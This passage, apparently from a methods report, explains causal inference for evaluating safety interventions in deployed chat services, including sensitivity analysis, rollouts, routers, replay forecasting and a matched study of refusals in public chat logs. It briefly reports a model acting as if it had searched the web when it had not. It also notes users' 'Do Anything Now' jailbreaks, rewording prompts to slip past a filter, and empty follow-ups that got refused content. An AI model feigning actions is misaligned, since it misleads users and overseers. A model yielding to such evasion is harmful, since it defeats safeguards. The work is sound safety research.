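These analyses test the sharp null. An operator interested in the average effect needs one that stays valid when gains and losses cancel out. For pairs, this takes only a small change. From each pair's difference D, the analyst subtracts the most that a hidden factor could add to it on average, which is

|D| × (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1),

and divides the mean of the results by a standard error that allows effects to vary.

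Fogarty (2019) proves in *Testing weak nulls in matched observational studies* that larger sets have no equally good solution. For a broad class of test statistics, any analysis that is valid whenever the average effect is zero must be too conservative when the sharp null is true.

The difficulty is that hidden bias can weight individual effects unequally. In the bias calculation, a unit's effect has a weight proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it was the treated unit. The two members of a pair always have the same weight. In a set of three with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the weights are 1/4, 3/16 and 3/16. If the unit with the largest weight also tends to have the largest effect, an analysis designed for the sharp null can reject the true average effect. In one of Fogarty's simulations, with sets of five and Γ = 6, a nominal 5% test rejected the true average 80%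 of the time.

His fully valid analysis is a worst-case form of inverse probability weighting. For a set of n units, if the analyst knew the probability p of the assignment that happened, dividing the set's difference by np would give an unbiased estimate of the set's average effect. Because p is unknown, the analyst uses the value of p that makes the estimate as small as Γ allows. For a set with one treated unit, this value is Γ/(n − 1 + Γ) if the difference is positive and 1/(Γ(n − 1) + 1) if it is negative.

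Fogarty gives an example with three units, in which the difference would be 5, −2 or −3, depending on which unit received the treatment. The average effect is zero. With Γ = 2, the worst-case probabilities of treatment are 1/2, 1/5 and 1/5, which can't all hold at once because they add up to only 9/10. Among probabilities that add up to 1, the worst that Γ = 2 permits are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Under these, the weighted estimate has an expected value of −0.42 instead of zero, which makes the test too cautious.

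The analyst can use the real worst-case lottery instead only when all three differences are known. The sharp null determines all three, but under the weak null the analyst knows only the one in the log.

The cost grows with the size of the set. In effect, the fully valid method puts a larger value in place of Γ in the formula for pairs:

Γₙ = Γ[Γ(n − 1) + 1]/(n − 1 + Γ).

With Γ = 1.5, this is 1.91 for sets of five and 2.16 for sets of twenty, the two sizes in the running example's full match. It approaches Γ² as sets get larger.

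Fogarty's alternative keeps Γ itself in the formula and weights each set by its size. In the example with three units, its expected value under the worst lottery is exactly zero, so it isn't too cautious under the sharp null. It can fail for the weak null only if bias makes the observed difference less likely to exceed the set's average effect in sets where that effect is larger. Fogarty doubts that this often matters in practice. In his simulations with continuous outcomes and Γ = 5, nominal 10% tests based on the alternative rejected the true average effect about 10% of the time or less in ten of eleven settings, and 13.8% of the time in the other. The fully valid method never rejected it.

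In survey data on smoking and lead in the blood, the choice of method affected the threshold in only one of two comparisons. Both methods gave a threshold of 2.01 with 250 pairs. With 150 sets of one smoker and five nonsmokers, the fully valid method gave 1.29 and the alternative gave 1.52.

The alternative is riskier for an operator who counts harmful answers, because its error rate reached 33% in one setting with 0/1 outcomes. Fogarty offers a third method for such outcomes, which uses an integer program to search every way of filling in the missing outcomes that agrees with the hypothesised average. It rejected a true average less than 2% of the time in every setting and took about 0.3 seconds or less on a laptop. It is the safest choice for a full match with a 0/1 measure of harm, unless the sets are all pairs.

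### When the hidden factor predicts harm imperfectly

The threshold of 1.91 for the 20 discordant pairs assumes the worst possible hidden factor, where every harmful conversation came through the old app and its partner did not. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) replaces this fixed pattern with a random one.

A 1964 study by Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers to nonsmokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. A hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of smoking by at least 5.59 before this result stopped being significant at the conventional 5% level. One candidate is a gene variant associated with both smoking and lung cancer. For a variant that raised the odds of smoking by that much to account for the result, every man who died in those pairs would have to have carried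 it, and none of the surviving partners could have. Genetic studies found a much weaker link with lung cancer, with odds about 30% higher for people with one copy.

Lin and colleagues add a parameter g, between 0 and 1/2, that limits how closely the hidden factor can track the outcome. In the simplest version, each person carries the factor with a probability between g and 1 − g. In the worst case, the man who died carries it with probability 1 − g and his partner with probability g. The chance that the man who died was the smoker is then

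g + (1 − 2g) × Γ/(1 + Γ).

Setting g = 0 gives the conventional analysis. With g = 0.1, the threshold for Hammond's study rises from 5.59 to 14.45. A more cautious version allows the factor to take intermediate values and restricts only its average, which gives a threshold of 8.84. For the 20 pairs of conversations, the threshold rises from 1.91 to 2.28, or to 2.20 in the more cautious version.

Results can be very sensitive to g. In the simplest version, the chance above can never exceed 1 − g, and overturning Hammond's result requires a chance of about 85%, so if g is above roughly 0.15, no Γ is large enough to overturn it, however strongly the factor affects smoking. The data can't determine g because the factor is unrecorded. An operator should report the threshold at g = 0 first, and use a positive g only with outside evidence of how well the suspected factor predicts harm. The method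 tests only the sharp null, so it doesn't replace Fogarty's methods for the average effect.

### Using an instrument

An operator can sometimes avoid the hidden confounder by finding an instrumental variable, which changes the chance of treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose the service sends conversations to one of two server pools, depending partly on the time of day. Pool A runs the filter by default and pool B doesn't, though engineers can override either setting. The analyst matches conversations from pool A to similar ones from pool B, and compares outcomes between the pools instead of between filtered and unfiltered conversations. The engineers' unrecorded reasons for overriding the default then don't bias the comparison, provided those reasons had nothing to do with the choice of pool.

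Zhu and colleagues extend IPPW to this design. Let Z be 1 for pool A and 0 for pool B, let D be 1 if the conversation got the filter, and let p be the post-matching probability of pool A. Their estimator is

θ̂ = Σ [Y(Z − p)/(p(1 − p))] / Σ [D(Z − p)/(p(1 − p))].

The numerator estimates how much the pool changes the harm rate, and the denominator estimates how much it changes the filtering rate. Both estimates adjust for remaining differences in the recorded covariates. If pool A raises the filtering rate from 20% to 70% and lowers the harm rate from 4.5% to 3%, the ratio is −1.5/50, or −0.03. This is an estimated drop of 3 percentage points in the chance of harm for each additional conversation filtered.

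To build a confidence set, the analyst tests each candidate value θ₀ by replacing Y with Y − θ₀D and checking whether the pool has any average effect on the new outcome. The set contains every θ₀ that the test does not reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that this set has at least its stated coverage in large samples if the analyst knows the true probabilities. In their simulations, the estimator had less bias and better coverage than the uncorrected version, even when the probabilities were estimated.

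The method requires the choice of pool, rather than the use of the filter, to be independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded covariates. An unrecorded variable that affects both the choice of pool and the outcome can therefore still bias the estimate. Pool A must also increase filtering on average. If it does so only slightly, the estimate's denominator is close to zero and the confidence set can become very wide.

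The ratio is an average effect of the filter under two more assumptions. The pool must affect harm only through the filter, which would be false if pool A also ran a newer model. And every conversation that the service would filter in pool B must be one it would also filter in pool A. The ratio is then the average effect on conversations whose filtering depends on the pool. It excludes conversations that engineers would have filtered in both pools, which may be the riskiest.

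## How safety interventions get assigned in deployment

The operator of an AI service can often read the exact rule that determined which conversations got an intervention, because software applied it. A medical researcher rarely knows exactly why a doctor gave one patient a drug and not another. The assignment rule determines the propensity score, and therefore whether the log contains any treated and untreated conversations that can be matched.

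| How the service assigns the intervention | Propensity score | Overlap | What matching can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on above a fixed risk score | 0 below, 1 above | None | Nothing |
| New version for everyone from a set date | 0 before, 1 after | None on the date | A before-and-after difference |
| Rollout by region or account tier | 0 or 1, given region, tier and date | None on those | The effect, if region or tier has no bearing on harm |
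| User's choice | Unknown, usually between 0 and 1 | Usually | The effect, if the log records the reasons for the choice |
| Random share of accounts | The share on that day | Full | The average effect |
| Router | 0 or 1, or the router's own probability | Only where the router randomises | The effect on queries that could have gone either way |
| Chance in the model's reply | Chance of that kind of reply to that prompt | For prompts that produce both kinds | The effect of the reply on those prompts |

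### A fixed threshold

Suppose the service turns the filter on whenever the opening prompt has a risk score above 0.7. Every matched pair then contains a filtered conversation and an unfiltered one with a lower risk score. The filtered conversation's post-matching probability of being filtered is 1. Reweighting can't correct for this because the opposite assignment could never have happened.

An analyst who omits the risk score from the covariates may not notice the mistake. A logistic regression on language, date and user history would still produce plausible propensity scores between 0 and 1, and the matched groups could pass every balance check on those covariates.

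The natural alternative is a regression discontinuity design, which compares conversations just above the threshold with those just below it. Prompts scored 0.701 and 0.699 are nearly the same, so a jump in harm between them is probably due to the filter. The design fails if users can choose their side of the threshold, for example by rewording a prompt until the filter switches off.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) applied the design to 412 million Facebook comments by American adults from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if the score passed a higher one.

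The thresholds did not fully determine the treatment, because a low-scoring comment could be removed after users reported it and other systems could exempt a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of treatment. This is the same ratio as in the example of the two server pools, but the instrument is which side of the threshold a comment's score falls on. Very few comments lie right at a threshold, so the researchers fitted regressions that gave less weight to comments farther away. Including a wider range of scores around the threshold adds data, but it also brings in comments that differ in other ways.

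For users with no recent violations, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.117 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151). Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so deletion cut later rule-breaking by about half. Deletion also reduced their posting that week by 4.6 comments, from an average of 13 just below the threshold. Over 28 days, the drop in posting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the drop in rule-breaking remained.

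Deletion also affected other people. In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, it prevented about 0.95 later interventions, or about 0.88 excluding the original author's comments. Treating each comment as a separate unit would have hidden this interference.

Hiding a comment had no clear effect on later behaviour. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that they could measure effects only at the thresholds Facebook used, and that they compared deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment visible. For the chat filter, an estimate at the 0.7 threshold would help an operator decide whether to lower it to 0.68. An operator deciding whether to remove the filter most needs to know its effect on prompts scored 0.95, which that estimate would not measure.

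### A switch on a set date

If a service moves everyone to a new model version on one day, the analyst can match each later conversation to an earlier one with a similar prompt. Because no conversations after the switch use the old version, the analyst has to assume that nothing else relevant changed between the two conversations' dates.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of OpenAI's guidelines became less common in production traffic than with the 15 August version. The estimated reduction was 65% both in difficult mental health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on the model.

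Besides updating the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that tests of a new safety router had begun (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing can change both the replies and the mix of conversations that each model receives. OpenAI reports that the 65% reduction for self-harm followed both the improved model and additional safeguards, so the figure covers the model and safeguards together.

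Measurement is also difficult. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates for events this rare. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Rates of bad replies also drift even when the model stays the same. OpenAI researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The median variation in these rates was larger within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts and other settings account for some of this. A small before-and-after difference is therefore weak evidence about a model. Reductions of 65–80% are harder to attribute to drift, but they don't separate the model's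 contribution from that of the other safeguards.

Tests on fixed prompts are better evidence about the model itself, because changes in traffic can't explain the gains. On sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. But OpenAI picked conversations likely to produce bad replies, and if it picked them partly because the older version had failed on them, the newer version would have an advantage. Clinicians also found 39–52% fewer undesired replies, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an earlier model, rather than with the August version. None of these figures measure what happened to users afterwards.

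A longer period before and after the switch would reduce random noise but include more unrelated changes. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further safety updates for sensitive conversations (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

### Staged rollouts and user choice

A rollout by region gives the analyst untreated conversations from the same dates. Suppose a service launches a new version in Canada but not in Britain. Harmful answers fall from 40 to 25 per 100,000 in Canada and from 30 to 25 in Britain. Subtracting Britain's drop of 5 from Canada's drop of 15 gives an estimated effect of 10 fewer harmful answers per 100,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the new version, Canada's rate would have fallen by as much as Britain's. Matching can make the two countries' prompts more alike, but it can't pair treated and untreated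 conversations from the same country and date.

Rollouts by account tier have the same problem, and tiers may differ more than regions do. Paying users may use a service for different things than free users do, so a free account with the same opening prompt may not be a good match for a paid one.

If users choose the intervention, most kinds of conversation will appear both with and without it, but the log may not record why users chose it. For example, a parent may turn on a stricter mode after finding a worrying exchange. Analysts then have to combine matching with a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders.

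A rollout is easiest to analyse when it gives the new version to a random share of accounts. If that share changes over time, the analyst still has to compare conversations from the same period. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a week and gives a new version that has no effect on harm to 10% of them in week one and 50% in week two, while the overall rate of harm rises from 1% to 2%. Combining the two weeks gives a harm rate of 1.83% with the new version and 1.36% without it, even though the rates are equal within each week.

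### Routers

Frauen and colleagues define the quantity of interest for a router as E[Y(a)], the average outcome if every query had gone to model a. Estimating it from a log requires adjusting for everything that influenced both the router's choice and the outcome. They leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for this adjustment. An operator can partly answer this by listing the router's inputs and checking that the log stores them.

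Matching conversations on the opening prompt alone is probably not enough to study ChatGPT's safety router. According to Turley's statement, the router works message by message and may switch temporarily to another model when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. The reason for a switch may therefore appear only in a later message.

Overlap can fail even when the logs record all the inputs. A router that always sends the same query to the same model has propensities of 0 and 1, just like a fixed threshold. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train routers on logs that contain only the chosen model's outcome. They assume overlap and use a doubly robust estimator, which works like augmented IPPW but without matched sets. It divides the error in each predicted outcome by the estimated probability of the router's choice, so the error is multiplied by 100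 if the query had an estimated 1% chance of going to the chosen model.

The operator can have the router record the assignment probabilities, which removes the need to estimate them. *Agentic Routing* (2026) describes a log format for this and a router that tries alternatives when the best choice is uncertain. This exploration creates overlap for borderline queries, but it adds little information about queries that the router sends to its most careful model with high confidence. Those may include the most dangerous queries.

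Routing each message separately complicates estimation because the model that answers one message influences what the user writes next. If a fair coin picked one of two models for each of ten messages, only about one conversation in 1,024 would get the careful model throughout. It is more practical to estimate the effect of one routing decision, using the conversation up to that point as the covariates, than the effect of a whole sequence of decisions.

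### Chance in the model's reply

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes using this randomness to estimate how features of a reply affect users. For example, the treatment could be a refusal and the outcome whether the user rewords the request. The propensity score is then the probability that the model refuses, given its full input.

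In the simplest version, the service generates a second reply to each prompt under the same conditions but doesn't show it to the user. The analyst keeps only the conversations in which exactly one of the two replies is a refusal. If the model refuses with probability q, the chance that the user saw a refusal and the hidden reply was an answer is q(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is the same. In the conversations kept, the user was therefore equally likely to have seen a refusal or an answer, whatever the value of q.

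The difference in average outcomes then estimates the effect of a refusal without any matching or propensity model. Unrecorded facts about the user can't bias this estimate, because they didn't affect which of the two replies came first. Each conversation's weight is proportional to q(1 − q), so prompts that the model always refuses or always answers get zero weight.

To weight conversations equally, the analyst has to know how likely the observed kind of reply was. Suppose the user saw a refusal. The analyst reruns the prompt until the model has refused r times, and calls the total number of runs T. On average, T/r is exactly 1/q. For a conversation in which the user saw an answer, the analyst counts answers instead, and T/r averages 1/(1 − q). The estimated effect is the mean of

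±Y × T/r,

with a plus sign for refusals and a minus sign for answers. Athey and colleagues suggest setting r between five and ten and excluding prompts with q close to 0 or 1. If q is 0.2 and r is 5, a conversation with a refusal takes 25 runs on average.

These weights are for all conversations in the chosen range of q. Applying them only to conversations whose spare reply differs would correct twice, because the odds in those conversations are already even.

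The log has to store the full context (including the system prompt), the user's query, the model version and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. If a service instead chooses between candidate replies with unequal probabilities, the log must store an unshown candidate and its probability relative to the shown one. If a router has a random component, analysts can also rerun it on stored queries to estimate unlogged probabilities.

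The rerun must behave as the service did at the time. Athey and colleagues give a simple check: among prompts that the model refuses in about 30% of reruns, about 30% of the original users should have received refusals. Most older models are still available, but providers have retired some, so it may no longer be possible to rerun the prompts in an old log.

The result is the effect of refusals as this particular model writes them, including any difference in tone or length. An operator can use it to decide whether to make the model refuse more borderline prompts, but it does not isolate the effect of withholding information. The next section describes a study of refusals in real chat logs that relies on the same kind of chance variation.

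### Replay and deployment simulation

If the outcome depends only on the reply, an operator can fill in the missing potential outcome directly by replaying the logs. In the running example, 156 harmful answers reached users in the 8,000 unfiltered conversations. An operator who stored those answers can run the filter on them and count how many it blocks. For a new model version, the operator can run the logged prompts through both versions and grade both sets of replies. The operator then needs matching only for what users do next, such as rewording a blocked request.

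Williams and colleagues tested how well replay forecasts a new model's behaviour. They took conversations from an earlier deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later applied the same grader to real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes.

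Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had previously caused failures, were correct in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of their six misses were in the extremism category, where the tests produced no failures in either model and so predicted no change.

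Forecasting the size of the rates was harder. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but individual forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two to five. In the worst case, replay predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, replay did not significantly outperform the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model (p = 0.66), but it did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

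These errors can differ from errors in estimating a model's effect. A forecast can fail because users start asking different questions, which doesn't change how two models compare on last month's prompts. However, most of the largest errors had another cause. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, it did not always misbehave at the same rate as in production. They suspect this was mainly because the replay software differed from the software used for the live service. Without such mismatches, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

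An operator should therefore replay both the old and new versions, rather than compare a replay of the new version with the old version's production rate. Some of the errors from the replay software will then cancel.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. In tests on internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, another model asked to identify the real session picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

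Replay becomes less reliable with each step. *The Replay Gap (2026)* describes this problem for agents that switch models partway through a task. The later steps in the log followed from the old model's actions, and the new model's actions might have led to a different situation. Reweighting the log is unlikely to fix this, because the old model had almost no chance of writing most of what the new one would write.

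Replay can still make matching more precise. If the service stores every draft, the operator can run the filter on the unfiltered conversations and find the first draft it would have blocked in each. Conversations with such a draft can then be matched to conversations in which the filter did block something. If the filter affects users only by blocking drafts, it has no effect on conversations in which it would block nothing. For example, if it would block something in 3% of conversations, including the other 97% would only add noise to the comparison.

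### What a randomised rollout adds

A randomised rollout records what users do after the reply and guarantees overlap for every kind of conversation it includes. The operator knows the propensities, and no unrecorded factor can influence them. Athey and colleagues suggest a version for comparing two models, in which both generate a reply, the service sends one at random, and the user rates it. The log also contains the unsent reply, so the analyst can focus on cases where the two replies differ in a relevant way.

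The main objection to withholding an intervention is that some users go without protection. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that exempting users from moderation leaves up content that may harm others, and that malicious users could exploit the exemption.

Rare harms also require large experiments. An operator needs about 470,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10 to 5 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Withholding the filter from one group would then lead to about 24 more harmful answers. A large service could run such a test quickly, but a small platform might never have enough traffic.

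If the operator randomises only conversations that currently get no filter, no one loses protection. In the running example, the operator could turn the filter on for a random half of the low-risk conversations that would otherwise go unfiltered. Detecting a drop in harm from 1% to 0.5% with the same power would take about 4,700 conversations in each group, or roughly five weeks of traffic. The experiment would show whether extending the filter to low-risk prompts is worthwhile, but not how the filter affects high-risk ones.

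## A matched study of refusals in real chat logs

Because a model's replies involve chance, it may refuse a request from some users and answer the same request from others. An analyst can use ordinary logs to compare what those users did next, without rerunning anything. In November 2026, Kireyev applied this idea to two public chat logs, using a method called RAW ("refusal aversion in the wild").

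The treatment is a refusal in the model's first reply. The outcome is re-engagement, meaning the user sends another message in the same conversation. The study does not measure harm, so a user who gives up after the model refuses a dangerous request counts as a loss, though a safety team might consider that a success.

Earlier evidence on how users react to refusals came from votes. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. According to Kireyev's summary, ethical refusals cut the win rate from 36% to 8%, but Pasch made no causal adjustment.

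### Two logs, 15 models and 19 cells

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that visitors to a free website had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Kireyev used only those in which the visitor chatted directly with one model. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Kireyev used a version of a later, larger WildChat release that keeps conversations flagged as unsafe.

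Each combination of a model and a pool of conversations forms a cell. Nine cells come from LMSYS, three from WildChat's ordinary traffic, and seven from a WildChat sample containing only risky prompts. The 19 cells cover 354,127 English conversations and 15 models, since four GPT models appear in two pools.

Thirteen cells passed Kireyev's tests of precision. Each had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 refusals after weighting, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 percentage points. For this last test, Kireyev treated conversations as independent.

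### Turning prompts into covariates

Refusals are uncommon in these logs, at about 2.5% of sampled LMSYS replies and under 1% of WildChat replies (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). Kireyev therefore analyses only conversations whose opening message scores above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation classifier. For Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, this leaves 2,207 of 21,586 conversations, and the model refused 537 of them.

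An embedding model converts each opening message into 1,024 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The moderation score is the 1,025th covariate. A language model then classifies the first reply as a refusal or not.

Kireyev assumes that these covariates leave no unrecorded confounder. The paper compares the remaining variation in refusals to a coin flip, but for most prompts one outcome is much more likely than the other. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times each through four small open models at a temperature of 1.0, the setting WildChat used. All five replies received the same label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) for 76% to 87% of prompts, depending on the model. The prompt also usually predicts the decision in Kireyev's WildChat cells. In the nine cells that passed, a randomly chosen refused conversation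 has a higher fitted propensity than a randomly chosen answered one 88% to 95% of the time.

### Four estimates of the same loss

Kireyev estimates the effect on the treated, which here is the change in re-engagement among the conversations that the model refused, in four ways:

- Score matching pairs a refused conversation with an answered one whose moderation score is within 0.1.
- Embedding matching requires scores within 0.01 and similar text, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical texts have a similarity of 1).
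- Augmented weighting, the main method, uses every conversation and combines a propensity model with an outcome model.
- Trimmed weighting does the same but drops conversations with fitted propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

All four would fail if an unrecorded confounder were at work, so their agreement is no evidence against one.

In the main method, let m̂₀ be the predicted chance that the user would re-engage after an answer, ê the fitted propensity and p the share of conversations refused. A refused conversation contributes

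(Y − m̂₀)/p,

and an answered one contributes

−[ê/(1 − ê)] × (Y − m̂₀)/p.

The estimate is the mean over all conversations. Kireyev's main text instead gives the formula for the average effect on everyone, but the worked example uses the mean over all conversations and reproduces the published result.

That example comes from the largest cell, GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, which refused 16.3% of 36,410 conversations. Ten of those conversations open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine and answered one. In one of the refused conversations, the user left. The outcome model had predicted a 29.3% chance of re-engagement after an answer, so this conversation contributes −0.293/0.163, or about −1.80. The user who got an answer also left, and the predicted chance of re-engagement there was 37.1%. That conversation contributes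 +2.24, which offsets the outcome model's predictions for such prompts, since they seem to be too high. The mean of all 36,410 contributions is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points in re-engagement.

### What the study found

The table gives the estimated change in re-engagement, in percentage points, for each of the 13 cells. The intervals allow for dependence between conversations from the same user in WildChat, and between near-identical prompts in LMSYS, which has no user identifiers.

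| Model | Pool | Refusals | Main estimate (95% interval) | Embedding matching | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | 884 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 | −15.3 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 600 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 | −32.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 | −18.9 |
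| GPT-4o | WildChat, ordinary | 540 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 537 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 766 | −4.9 (−11.5 to 1.8) | −6.2 | −14.1 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 898 | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) | −10.6 | −16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, ordinary | 978 | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) | −1.5 | −13.1 |
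| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 2,994 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | 1,226 | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) | 1.5 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 2,613 | 8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) | 7.0 | 6.1 |

Seven cells show significant losses, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The share of users who continue varies widely between cells, which effects in percentage points don't show. Figures in Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors imply that refusals cut re-engagement by 24% to 51% in relative terms in the seven significant cells. They also imply that fewer than 2% of the GPT-4.1-mini users would have continued after an answer, so refusals could not have lowered re-engagement in that cell by more than 2 points.

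Automated use may be part of the reason, since a script that sends one prompt and collects one reply never re-engages, whatever the model does. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that 39% of conversations in the larger WildChat release begin with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, with large spikes after September 2024. The GPT-4.1-mini conversations date from April to July 2025.

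Kireyev notes that the loss shrinks across the three dated GPT-4 models, from 17.4 to 9.8 points. The difference between the first and last is only about 1.2 standard errors, treating the cells as independent, and the models also served different users in different months. GPT-4o's loss is 7.6 points on ordinary traffic and 2.9 on the risky sample, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. The gap is smaller in relative terms, with re-engagement falling by 42% on ordinary traffic and 29% on the risky sample.

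### What the matches leave unbalanced

The Koala-13b result depends heavily on the quality of the comparison. Without adjustment, users were 21 percentage points less likely to re-engage after a refusal. Score matching reduces this gap to 16 points, embedding matching to 10.6 and the main method to 3.1. According to Kireyev, the gap shrinks because the model mostly refuses risky prompts, and people who send those prompts are less likely to continue anyway.

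Some of the matches are exact. For example, two LMSYS users sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech in the style of a gangster. One user was refused and left, while the other got an answer and continued, and the wording of the request can't explain the difference. Public logs contain many identical requests, partly because people share jailbreak prompts online, which are meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Zhao and colleagues counted 2,337 uses of one such prompt, called "Do Anything Now", by 531 users.

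Other matched requests share only a template. Vicuna-13b refused a request for "something bad" to say when cursing at neighbours, and answered one for "something harmful" to say when destroying someone's house. The two requests have a cosine similarity of 0.90 and their moderation scores differ by 0.006, but the model may well be more likely to refuse one than the other, which could bias the estimate.

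Score matching can produce pairs with almost nothing in common. One pair matches a refused request for Python code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve, because both have moderation scores of about 0.012. The model would hardly ever refuse the exam question, so the pair has almost no overlap. The limit of 0.1 is very loose for these data. In the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, half the conversations have scores between 0.01 and about 0.07, and any two of these can be matched.

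Across the 13 cells, the median gap between score matching and the main estimate is 4.4 points, compared with 1.2 for embedding matching. Most of the larger gaps make refusals look worse, as one would expect if differences in content remain. But embedding matching still differs from the main estimate by more than five points in four cells, including Koala-13b and the March 2023 GPT-4, where the gap is 13.2 points.

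The two estimates could differ even if neither is biased. Embedding matching found only 61 pairs for Vicuna-13b's 537 refusals and 330 pairs for the March 2023 GPT-4's 884, so it mainly covers prompts that people send repeatedly. Refusing those prompts may have a different effect from refusing unusual ones.

The most direct check on leftover differences in wording is to keep only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, which Kireyev did for the three largest risky WildChat cells. The estimate moved from −11.9 to −11.7 points for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, from −3.8 to −3.3 for the January 2024 one, and from 7.0 to 4.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Looser wording matches therefore contribute little to the embedding estimates for the two GPT-4 Turbo cells.

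### Users who try again

Refusals appear to raise re-engagement by 8.2 points in the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, the only positive main estimate above one point. If all 29,936 conversations were independent, the confidence interval would run from 6.0 to 10.3. But 76% of them come from IP addresses that appear more than once. When Kireyev groups conversations by address, the standard error becomes 6.55 times as large and the interval includes zero. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 700 independent conversations.

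The wider interval spans 28 points, more than twice the limit for inclusion, but the cell stays in the panel because the limit applies to the unclustered interval. Grouping by near-identical prompts instead of by address gives an interval of 0.3 to 16.0, which excludes zero. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that addresses identify users imperfectly, since one person may use several networks and several people may share one.

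Kireyev had a language model classify what users wrote after a refusal. In the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, 78% of the non-empty messages repeated the request or escalated it. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% of messages after an answer. Empty messages explain much of the apparent re-engagement, since they made up 41% of all the follow-up messages. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained the content the model had just refused to provide.

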